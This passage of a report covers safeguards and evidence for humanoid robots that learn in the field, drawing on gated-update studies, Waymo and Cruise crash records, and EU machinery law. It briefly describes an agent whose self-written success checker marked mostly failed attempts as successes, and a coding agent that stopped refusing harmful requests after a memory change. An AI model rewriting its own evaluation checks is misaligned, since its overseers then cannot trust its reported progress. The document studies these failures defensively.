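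A "small change" is also hard to define. A slight change to the weights might greatly alter behaviour in some rare situation, and the coding agent that stopped refusing harmful requests had changed only its memory. Nguyen and colleagues cite CBF-RL as an example of this layer, but it restricts the robot's movements during training and does not cap the size of later updates. More encouragingly, they find that recent systems increasingly store what they learn in small add-on modules, which are easier to test and remove than changes to the main weights.

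### Testing the update in simulation

A simulator or world model then tests the proposed grasp before the robot attempts it. There is good evidence that such tests can improve performance. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, an AI agent repeatedly revised the software that directs a robot. Performance got worse within a few rounds when the system accepted every revision, but success on simulated tasks rose from 51 to 67 per cent when it accepted only versions that beat the current one. In another simulated study, a robot that adopted new policies only after verifying an improvement reached 73.8 per cent, compared with 65.8 per cent for updates on a fixed schedule.

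These figures measure finished tasks, not safety. Testing can also slow learning. In a simple artificial pushing task, a very cautious test rejected every proposed update, and a less cautious one accepted 31.6 per cent of them. In separate runs, a system that accepted every update learned better than systems using either test.

A more serious weakness is that the simulator may no longer match the robot. If it still models the old gripper, a grip that was gentle with the old fingers but is crushing with the new ones may pass the simulator's check. Someone would probably update the simulator after a repair, but worn joints and drifting sensors also change the robot, with no repair to prompt an update. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a wrong model of the body can undermine every check that relies on it.

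Better simulators solve only part of the problem. The GaussGym platform can build a realistic copy of a robot's workplace from phone scans, but a scan of the kitchen doesn't show that the robot has a loose wrist joint. Luo and colleagues recommend following simulation with physical trials that have safeguards. For example, the robot might first try its new grip on a soft dummy hand, with a separate limit on how much force it can apply.

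The test also needs a reliable way to recognise success. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that explored a simulated world and saved its own program for doing this. The program later marked 699 attempts as successful, but 91 per cent of them had failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, while two similar runs without the program reached 15.5 and 23.6 per cent. A robot should therefore not be able to rewrite the test used to decide whether it has improved.

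### Keeping the skills that matter for safety

An update can pass the simulation because it makes the robot better at grasping cups on average, but still erase a skill the robot rarely uses, such as letting go when it has trapped someone's fingers. Nguyen and colleagues propose a rule called monotonicity. Under this rule, engineers list the abilities that matter for safety, and the system rejects any update that makes one of them worse, however much it improves everything else.

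They know of no humanoid that enforces this rule. The closest working design seems to be Wang, Jie and colleagues' *RegenHarness* (2026), which manages how a robot plans and carries out long tasks. It analyses records of past missions and proposes changes to its own settings, such as how it recovers from a failure. Each change must pass a fixed set of tests and be authorised before release. It takes effect only between missions, and operators can return to an earlier version. The part that proposes changes cannot weaken the tests.

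This is a good model for gated updates, but it does not fill the gap that Nguyen and colleagues found. The researchers demonstrated it on a four-legged robot that inspects a warehouse. The system changes settings but not the weights of the robot's models, so it avoids the hardest part of the problem. Luo and colleagues note that the demonstration recorded how the system runs but did not measure whether its revisions improved the robot.

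Even a strict rule against losing skills must let the robot forget some things. Luo and colleagues point out that a new gripper may make an old force setting useless while the strategy of releasing the object, backing away and trying again still works. The list of protected skills should therefore describe results, such as "releases trapped fingers within half a second", and let the robot change the movements that achieve them.

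Someone has to list the skills to test. If nobody thinks to include how to avoid trapping people's fingers, the robot can lose that skill and still pass every test. Small losses of skill are also easy to miss in a short trial.

### Does the robot still want what people want?

A robot may perform a newly learned grasp perfectly and still be pursuing the wrong goal. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want a check that the robot's objectives still match what its operator and users intend. They consider this check especially important when a robot writes its own rewards or chooses its own tasks, because people may never have looked at those rewards or tasks.

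Language models are already quite good at writing reward functions. In a system called Eureka, a language model wrote them as computer code, used them to train simulated robots and revised the code according to the results. Its reward functions beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of tasks across 29 simulated environments. Because the functions are code, a person can read them and compare one version with the next.

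Suppose the kitchen robot writes itself a reward for never dropping a cup. A reviewer can easily see that the reward doesn't depend on how hard the robot squeezes, if she thinks to check. But even skilled engineers leave things out of the rewards they write themselves, and a reviewer who reads a hundred proposed rewards a week will miss some omissions. This kind of review is probably good at catching goals that are plainly wrong but much worse at catching goals that are incomplete.

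### Pausing and rolling back

The last layer lets people pause the learning, return the robot to a version they know to be safe, and block all updates to some components. It is the only one of the five layers that still works after a bad update has taken effect.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that software could do part of this work. ShieldAgent, a program that supervises other software agents, turns written safety policies into rules that a computer can check. Its recall was 90.1 per cent, so it missed about one violation in ten. A version for robots might check proposed updates against safety standards, but it would need to miss far fewer violations to replace human approval.

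Rolling a robot back to an earlier version can be unsafe if its hardware has changed. The last safe version of the kitchen robot was safe with its old gripper. If the family restores that version after the repair, the robot will use the old force settings with stronger fingers. Luo and colleagues say that operators should restore a complete set of compatible parts, because an old grasping policy may not work with a newer memory or world model. For the kitchen robot, that could mean refitting the old gripper or keeping the robot away from cups until engineers have tested a new combination.

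The experience that caused the problem may also remain in the robot's training data after a rollback. If the robot recorded a crushing grip as a success, the next round of learning could bring the habit back. A survey that Luo and colleagues cite found much stronger evidence for methods that screen updates than for methods that repair what later versions inherit. Reversing an update also can't undo an injury such as a broken finger, so it is a poor substitute for a limit on force.

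A robot's learning software should not control the robot's safety controls. Luo and colleagues recommend giving the software only the permissions it needs for the current experiment. A separate service should manage the emergency stop, workspace boundaries, calibration of safety-critical parts and approval of updates. They also think human attention is most useful at particular moments, such as before an irreversible contact, when two measures of success disagree, or when an update would change a safety component. This is more realistic than asking someone to watch the robot all day.

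### Measuring a machine that changes

Most tests score one version of a robot on one day. Nguyen and colleagues instead propose four measures that track a robot over time.

The adaptation rate measures how quickly the robot recovers after something changes. Suppose the kitchen robot safely put away 90 of every 100 cups before the repair and 60 just after it, then 70, 80 and 86 after successive updates. If the engineers count any score within 5 per cent of the old one as a recovery, the robot has recovered after three updates, so its adaptation rate is one third.

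The transient cost is the total performance lost during recovery. If the robot handles 100 cups at each stage, and mishandles 30, 20, 10 and 4 more than it would have before the repair, the transient cost is 64 cups. Two robots could recover equally fast even if one mishandled far more cups.

The forgetting rate is the average drop from the robot's best past score on each old skill to its present score. This average can hide the most important loss. If nine skills are unchanged and the robot's success at freeing trapped fingers falls from 99 to 49 per cent, the forgetting rate is only 5 percentage points. Anyone using this measure to decide whether to release a robot should look at each safety skill separately.

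The safety-regression rate is the share of versions that break the robot's protected limits. If 2 of 100 versions break them, the rate is 2 per cent, whether the robot bumped into a chair or pushed someone downstairs. The rate also counts a dangerous version that ran for a month the same as one that ran for a minute.

These measures are useful, but no standard test applies them to humanoids. HumanoidBench has 27 tasks for a simulated humanoid and doesn't test how the robot copes with lasting change. LIBERO comes closer because it includes tasks that a robot must learn one after another, but the robot's joints don't wear out and its hand is never replaced. Nguyen and colleagues think researchers could build the missing test mostly from existing parts. The test would have to set the tasks, since a robot that picks its own can score well by avoiding whatever it does badly.

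Until such a test exists, a buyer has no good way to compare two companies' claims that their robots learn safely.

### What nobody can guarantee

Even if every layer works as designed, the robot may still hurt someone while it is learning, because the layers check an update after the robot has gathered the experience behind it. Luo and colleagues treat the learning period and the updated robot's later behaviour as separate sources of danger. If the robot tries out grips on real cups while people are reaching for them, a cap on the next update will not protect their fingers, but a filter on its movements might, as might practising in simulation or on a dummy.

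Engineers also cannot prove that a physical robot will only improve. Researchers have long imagined a machine that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial, but Nguyen and colleagues consider this impractical. Current systems rely on tests instead, and a test shows only how the robot behaved in its condition and surroundings that day. A month later, a joint may have worn, or the family it lives with may have learned to step aside for it while visitors have not.

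Each layer still protects people only from dangers that somebody has described. A fixed filter can enforce limits on speed, force and distance fairly well, but a household robot that stays within those limits can still learn to put the bleach away where a toddler can reach it.

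## How much evidence of safety is enough, and what has experience shown?

People can assess a household robot's safety by letting it work and counting the injuries, even though nobody can list every dangerous habit it might learn. The count also includes injuries from dangers that no engineer has described, such as bleach on a low shelf. But serious injuries are rare, so a robot that has hurt nobody may be safe or may not have run for long.

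### The rule of three

Suppose a robot seriously injures people at an average rate of *r* per hour, and every hour carries the same risk. The chance that it works for *n* hours without injuring anyone is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

Someone testing the robot wants *n* to be so large that a robot with this injury rate would be unlikely to pass by luck. If she accepts a 5 per cent chance of that, she needs e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives rn ≥ ln 20, which is about 3, so

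n ≥ 3/r

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no injuries in 3,000 hours can say with 95 per cent confidence that the injury rate is below one in 1,000 hours. This means that a robot with a rate of one in 1,000 hours or worse would have hurt somebody in at least 95 out of 100 such tests. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the robot's rate is below that level.

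In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. A real fleet will probably have some deaths, and measuring a rate this low to within 20 per cent would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths. The same 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Safer cars would need even longer tests. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish the safety of driverless cars before their release.

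Testing a home robot looks more manageable. To show that it causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours, its maker needs about 3 million hours of operation without one. A thousand robots running eight hours a day collect 8,000 hours a day, so the test takes 375 days. If one serious injury happens during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 593 days.

One injury per million hours is not a strict standard for a popular product. If a million households owned a robot that barely met it, the robots would seriously injure about 2,900 people a year. The calculation also assumes that all hours are equally risky. Safely folding towels in an empty flat is weak evidence that a robot would be safe at a children's party, so the maker should count hours with people nearby separately.

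### A new version every week

If the robots' shared behaviour changes once a week, each version collects only 56,000 hours of operation. A week without a serious injury then rules out only rates above about one per 18,700 hours. At that rate, the thousand robots would seriously injure about 156 people a year, compared with about three at the target rate.

After a year without safety incidents, the maker could fairly say that its versions had been safe on average. That is some evidence that its process for producing updates is safe, but much weaker evidence that the latest version is, because that version might be the first bad one.

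The maker could test each weekly version fully by running about 54,000 robots at once, but this would expose many people to a version not yet shown to be safe. If that version injured someone every 18,700 hours of operation, the fleet would hurt about 160 people before the week was over.

The problem is far worse if each robot learns separately in its own home. After the first week no two robots behave alike, so nobody can simply add their hours together. Each robot's own 56 hours can rule out only rates above one serious injury in about 19 hours. The AgiBot robots that learned shop work avoided this by sharing one policy. But sixteen robots collect only 64 robot-hours in four hours, and their policy changed repeatedly in that time.

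### When old evidence still counts

Throwing away all earlier safety evidence after every update seems too strict. If an update changes only which shelf a robot puts cups on, last month's record of not hitting people should still count for a lot.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives one reason for carrying evidence over when the learned part of a car changes. If a simple, separate safety system can bring the car to a stop and catches most failures, the car's overall risk may stay roughly constant. Zhao and colleagues call this only a first approximation, because new behaviour can produce failures that the safety system never had to catch before.

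They also worked out how much old evidence is worth if an update might have made the car less safe. Their method starts with what an assessor can justify believing before the road tests, then makes the most pessimistic assumptions that fit those beliefs, so that the final confidence is never too high. In their example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that version A of a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Version A then needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor starts with only 10 per cent confidence, it needs 476 million.

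After version A has driven its 69 million miles, the company replaces it with version B. How many miles B needs to drive depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B must drive without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of one in a hundred requires 19 million miles. With a doubt of one in five, version B needs more than twice as many miles as version A did, even though A's record counts in B's favour. Zhao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox. It arises because the assessor had strong reasons for trusting A's design, but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A.

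The argument therefore depends on the evidence for that confidence. With gated updates, someone can cite tests of the new version and a list of the safety skills it has kept. When a robot updates itself overnight, nobody has checked the new version, and 99 per cent would be a rash guess because training on one task can easily erase what the robot learned on another.

Evidence of safety also loses value when a machine's surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the habit of reusing either all of the old evidence or none of it. Their example is a car that has driven through a winter without failing and will now drive in summer in the same city. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer conditions are no worse, 1,000 trouble-free winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones. Collecting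 more winter evidence helps less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about summer. They kept the car's software fixed and left updates for later work.

A company can respond to all this by starting small. The 2026 paper *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys cars in stages and uses the evidence from each stage to set the limits of the next. Like van de Poel's gradual scaling-up, this contains the risk early on, but it works badly if the machine changes faster than the stages advance.

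### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have by far the best public record. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
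| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

These figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved. It had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, than human drivers would have had.

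Waymo calculated the crash rates for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. It included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Since crashes are more common in dense districts, it gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate for "any reported injury" to compensate. It made no correction for crashes that caused serious injuries or deployed airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. The mileage data don't show the time of day, so Waymo could not adjust for the greater danger of driving late at night.

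Waymo's total is now very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not meet their standard of proof. Their figure applies to a fleet with no deaths, and people have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to make a meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

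Outside researchers should check a company's favourable account of its own product. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published such a check in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. During those years, driverless-car companies had to report even minor bumps that a human driver would ignore. The researchers therefore reviewed 736 crashes from several companies and judged that an ordinary person would have told the police about only 22 per cent of them. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

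That second figure almost matches Waymo's own. Results varied more by city, with crashes 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, they were 4 per cent higher. The size of the advantage clearly depends on which crashes are counted and where, but only a very large error would eliminate it.

Waymo's cars have a lower rate of injury claims than human drivers, and very little of the difference is because the cars are newer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for people driving the latest cars.

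IIHS is more worried about the data than about the cars. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. The institute says the present system could not keep track of a large expansion.

### School buses and closed lanes

Two embarrassing failures occurred despite low crash rates. In October 2025 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove round it, close to children who were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault caused cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus to set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

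According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November. Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July. If those dates are right, the fault was introduced after those miles were driven, so they were evidence about earlier versions of the software.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo finished installing a software update on 17 November and said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. But Austin's schools told the regulator about five more incidents that month, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining others from January 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that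 the regulator opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the update had worked. Someone at Waymo had approved the update as the solution, but most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the new software, and the inquiry has not yet established why.

The other failure was on freeways. Waymo's taxis had eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Soon afterwards, a taxi tried to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing the traffic, and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder. California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo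 then stopped using freeways everywhere. News of two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars followed on 30 November. One concerned closed lanes, and the other concerned cars failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. Its published comparison excludes freeways, so even a long series of these incidents would not change it. An excellent driving record in town does not rule out danger to road workers on freeways.

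The episode supports one of the defenders' claims, that people can stop a machine after release. The regulator acted within days of the worst incidents, and Waymo could withdraw from freeways without closing its service. But Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once that year. The first halt evidently did not solve the problem.

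### The Cruise injury in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, braked hard but hit her too, and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the accident as a collision with the side of the car, so the taxi pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. The woman was underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet. She suffered severe injuries.

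Few human drivers would have avoided the first impact, but almost any would have realised that a person might be under the car. Cruise's programmers had given the car a sensible rule for minor crashes without making sure it could recognise a serious one. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision.

Cruise's handling of the accident damaged the company as much as the accident itself. When its staff met officials the next day, they played a video of the accident but did not mention the dragging. Outside lawyers hired by the company later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing that part. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports to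 the federal regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

All the statistics in this field depend on companies reporting what happened. Leaving out one of three injuries would make a machine look a third safer. Comparisons between companies also require mileage. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes that a person would have reported, compared with 89 for Waymo, but without knowing how far Cruise's cars had driven, nobody can say which company was safer.

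### What the taxis show about learning in the field

Waymo's taxis don't learn in the field. The company says it evaluates each new software release against approval guidelines before use. The taxis' safety record is therefore evidence about updates that are checked before release, and about Waymo's checks in particular, but not direct evidence about machines that learn in the field.

It is quite good evidence for that gate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts an early comparison, over 7.1 million miles, that found an injury-crash rate 80 per cent below the human one. The figure is now 82 per cent, after many software changes and much more driving. The two studies used somewhat different methods, but Waymo's releases do seem to have stayed safe on average, although the school buses show that the average can hide a bad release.

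Gated updates also give each version time to build up a safety record. Waymo's cars averaged nearly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. By the rule of three, a release must drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it has fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, which takes about four weeks. If the software changed every week, a week without such a crash could rule out only rates above about 3.6 times the human rate. Showing that a release causes fewer deaths than human drivers would take well over a year, even if it stayed in use unchanged.

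Waymo combines all its releases in the published figures, and says that splitting them up would weaken the statistics. This is true for rare harms, but weaker statistics are less of a problem for common ones. In 4 million miles, human drivers would have about 15 crashes with a reported injury, and Waymo's cars have averaged about three. If a new release had 15 over the same distance, the company could notice in less than a year. Outsiders could notice too if Waymo published these figures for each release.

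The best-known public trial of software that learns in use was Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched on 23 March 2016 and withdrawn within a day after Twitter users corrupted it. Some of its worst messages came from users telling it to repeat them, not from learning. Microsoft had tested Tay beforehand and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but missed the one that users found. It also had seemingly excellent evidence from China, where its similar chatbot XiaoIce was talking to about 40 million people, though presumably few of them were trying to corrupt it. Microsoft could delete Tay's messages, but a robot that learned from the wrong people might injure someone.

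### Robots in homes, streets and crowds

Nobody publishes a record like Waymo's for humanoids, delivery robots or home robots. The public evidence consists mostly of videos and lawsuits.

In February 2025 a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree lurched towards spectators at a festival in China. In a video from May, a Unitree robot hanging from a small crane began thrashing its arms and legs next to two men. In September a delivery robot in West Hollywood moved into the path of a man on a mobility scooter, and they collided. In June 2026 somebody filmed a humanoid kicking a child in the chest.

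A lawsuit filed in November 2025 makes more serious allegations. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot company Figure, claims the company dismissed him for raising safety concerns. He says its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one of them malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies his claims and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

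These cases are good evidence that some robots can hurt people badly, and that makers don't always control who stands near their robots. The cases can't be used to estimate how often people get hurt. A robot that kicks one child in 10 million hours among children is probably safer than many family dogs, and one that does it every 500 hours should not be near children, but a video of the kick would look the same for both. Videos also tend to show spectacular accidents, so a robot that slowly learns to crowd an elderly man on the stairs is unlikely to get much attention.

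None of these incidents is known to have resulted from learning in the field. This is mildly reassuring only if many robots were learning in the field at the time, and there is little evidence that many were.

Makers could improve the evidence with little effort by publishing the hours their robots spend near people, along with every injury and near miss. Near misses would be especially useful. If a robot has 100 near misses for each time it hits someone, its maker can detect a change for the worse about 100 times sooner by counting near misses. This assumes that the ratio stays roughly the same, but it may well change when a robot learns a new way of moving.

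### Safer than whom?

All these calculations need a target rate that statistical methods cannot determine. Most companies and researchers compare driverless cars with the average human driver, which is the right way to estimate how many injuries the cars prevent, because average drivers are the people the cars replace.

The average human driver is a rather low standard for a machine, though, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A higher standard would be harder to meet and would also take longer to prove. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol played a part in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. If the deaths in those crashes would all have been avoided had the drivers been sober, and sober people drove nearly all the miles, the death rate for sober drivers would be about 0.64 per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 470 million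 miles without a death to show that it matched this rate.

In some of its tests, Waymo compares its system with a careful driver, one who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. But it says nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because there is no record of how many miles people drive in that condition.

Whether a self-driving car seems safe enough depends partly on what "careful" means, as an accident in January 2026 shows. A Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that by its calculations an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. But that comparison begins when the child appears. A very careful driver might already have been going at 10 because, as NHTSA notes, it was drop-off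 time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to other safety specialists, the engineer Phil Koopman argues that average failure rates are not enough. He also worries about negligent driving and about the transfer of risk from one group to another. A car that saved ten passengers but killed five more pedestrians would improve the average, and the pedestrians' families could fairly object. Waymo's figures for pedestrians and cyclists show no sign of such a transfer. The school bus incidents better illustrate his concern about negligence, since a human driver who kept passing the buses would be in trouble however few people she had injured.

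An even stricter standard would compare a new machine with the best one available. If a new company's taxis had serious-injury crashes at half the rate of human drivers, their rate would still be nearly ten times Waymo's. They would prevent injuries in a city without driverless taxis, but cause more where people switched to them from Waymo. To prove that it matched Waymo's rate, the new company would need to drive about 270 million miles without a serious injury, which no company could do before release. Making this standard a condition of entry would therefore reserve the market for the first company to enter it.

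Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation in which releasing cars only slightly safer than humans prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a strong argument for cars, as long as they do improve and the early ones don't put the public off. The careful driver is a reasonable target, and the average driver is a reasonable minimum for a limited release, with a separate rule against repeated negligence. An update should be compared with the best available machine, because the company already owns it. A new release that is far safer than people but more dangerous than last month's should not go out without a very good reason.

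Home robots are harder to judge because nobody records the rate at which people scald someone while carrying hot pans. The RAND argument is also much weaker for these robots, because delaying their release usually means lost time for a family, not deaths. The most useful comparison may be with a version of the same robot that no longer learns. If that version carries soup safely and the learning one is only faster, a family has little reason to accept any extra scalds.

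## What do laws and standards require before and after release?

Lawmakers have to set conditions for selling a robot before there is any record of the injuries it causes. Suppose the maker of the kitchen robot, a home humanoid that learns in the field, wants to sell it in Munich from March 2027. The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive that, according to a European Commission report, had gaps in its coverage of AI and robots.

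Robots that reached the market under the old directive before that date may stay on sale. A learning robot bought now could therefore keep changing for years, although its maker only had to meet rules from 2006.

### Machine or household appliance?

It is uncertain whether the Machinery Regulation covers the kitchen robot. The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. In the preamble, the EU gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. A robot with Wi-Fi that washes dishes and is supplied only to families could also count as a household appliance. An authority might reply that a machine that walks around and lifts heavy objects poses dangers nobody had in mind when exempting washing machines. That seems the better reading, but the exclusion sets no limit on weight, strength or the ability to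 learn.

The maker of an appliance can assess its safety without an outside body. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would probably not treat the appliance's AI as "high-risk", because it does so only when an outside body has to assess the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, excludes assessments required only because of radio interference. The EU's general product safety rules would still apply. They require anyone assessing a consumer product to consider its ability to learn where that is relevant, but the maker can do the assessment.

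### Who checks the robot?

If the German authorities decide that the robot is machinery, it will need a conformity assessment. Most makers of machinery carry out this assessment themselves, then declare that the product meets the requirements and attach the CE mark. For some categories, though, an independent organisation called a notified body must take part. Two of these categories cover safety components, and systems built into a machine, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure a safety function. A safety function is a protective measure, such as stopping the robot when someone gets too close.

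The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Its preamble says the outside check does not apply to software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A hand-written stopping rule is therefore exempt, while a person detector that keeps training in the home needs the check. The rule is less clear for a detector that was trained before sale and can no longer learn, because nobody programmed its function in the ordinary sense. The European Union justifies the check by citing such systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data, and a network that has stopped learning can have all of these.

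| Part of the kitchen robot | Does its learning trigger an outside check? |
|---|---|
| Person detector that stops the robot and keeps learning | Yes |
| Person detector that learned before the sale and then froze | Unclear |
| Hand-written rule that stops the robot | No |
| Policy for walking and carrying pans that keeps learning | No, unless it also performs a safety function |

The last row is the most worrying. The notified body examines only a safety system that learns, so the maker could combine a fixed stopping rule with a walking policy that changes every night and never need an outside check of what the machine learns. This makes some sense because a fixed stopping rule works whatever the policy learns. But such a rule did not prevent the guest from being scalded, and no outsider would have had to examine the learned behaviour that caused it.

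When a notified body does take part, the maker can choose among three procedures. In a type examination, the body approves a design and the maker ensures that each robot matches it. Under full quality assurance, the body approves and monitors the maker's system for designing, producing and testing its robots. Under unit verification, the body checks each machine individually, which would be very expensive for a mass-market robot and would still happen before the robot had lived with a family.

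Full quality assurance seems the best fit for a machine that changes, because the assessing body can examine how the maker produces and tests updates. It suits updates that must pass checks before release better than learning in the field, because when each robot changes itself at home, the maker may have no later decision for the quality system to control.

### What the robot may teach itself

The robot must meet the regulation's safety requirements regardless of who carries out the assessment. The maker must assess hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as part of the robot's "intended evolution". For the kitchen robot, the maker must therefore assess how a reward for speed will change the way it carries pans, as well as test the slow, careful robot that leaves the factory.

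Several requirements apply specifically to self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy. Their control systems must not let them act outside their defined task and movement space. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Rolling back to an older version of the software would be one way to do that, provided that version still suits the robot's hardware.

The limit on tasks protects people more when the maker defines the task narrowly. "Carry closed containers between the worktop and the table at no more than 0.5 metres per second" rules out the dangerous habit, while "Help with household chores" rules out almost nothing. The European Union requires a defined task but does not specify how narrow the definition must be. Limits on where a robot may operate have a similar problem, since it can scald someone without leaving the kitchen.

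A much stricter rule says the maker must prevent changes to settings or rules that the machine generates itself, including while it is learning, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. Read literally, this comes close to banning any learning in the field that affects safety. Almost any change in how a humanoid moves near people could be dangerous, and nobody can prove in advance that a neural network will never make a dangerous one.

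Authorities may read the rule less literally. The regulation also allows for objectives that the state of the art makes impossible to meet, in which case the maker must come as close as it can. The rule on self-made changes appears beside requirements for safety functions, so a maker could argue that it protects only the settings of those functions, but the wording also covers settings and rules in general. On a sensible reading, the robot may learn where the cups go, but it may learn to carry pans only within limits it cannot alter.

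Nguyen and colleagues put a similar condition into their mathematical definition of a good self-evolving humanoid. Every version must remain within a set of safe states, however useful an unsafe version would be. They also subtract points when a robot changes faster than anyone can verify the changes or loses skills it already had. The Machinery Regulation has a requirement like the first condition but doesn't limit how fast a robot may learn, so a maker could update a robot every night if it could show that each change was safe.

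### Records, supervisors and falls

The robot must record data about how its software-based safety systems make decisions, and the maker must keep each record for a year. Authorities can request the data, with reasons, to check that the robot meets the requirements. The rule allows no other purpose, so a guest who wants the records for a lawsuit may have to argue that she can use them. Even then, they may not help her much, because they would show that the robot detected her and braked but might not show why it was hurrying with a full pan.

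Two other duties could fill part of that gap. The robot must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. It must also log safety software uploaded after the sale and keep that log for five years after each upload. A careful maker would treat every new set of weights as a software change and keep a copy, but the regulation does not specifically require makers to keep old policies. A record that the software changed is much less useful than the policy itself.

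For mobile machines that work autonomously, the Machinery Regulation also requires a supervisory function "where relevant". A supervisor must be able to receive information remotely and stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor need not watch all the time, but the machine must send an alert when there is danger, and it must not operate if the function is switched off. The rule suits a robot tractor on a building site but is harder to apply in a home. The supervisor there could be a parent with a phone, who may be asleep when the alert arrives, or an employee of the maker, whom many families would not want looking into their home through the robot's cameras.

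Some general requirements are also hard for a humanoid to meet because it needs power to stay upright. A machine must be stable enough not to fall over, and a power cut must not create a hazard. The emergency-stop rules are easier to meet because they allow protective movements such as sitting down, but the maker would still have to explain what happens if the battery fails while the robot is on the stairs.

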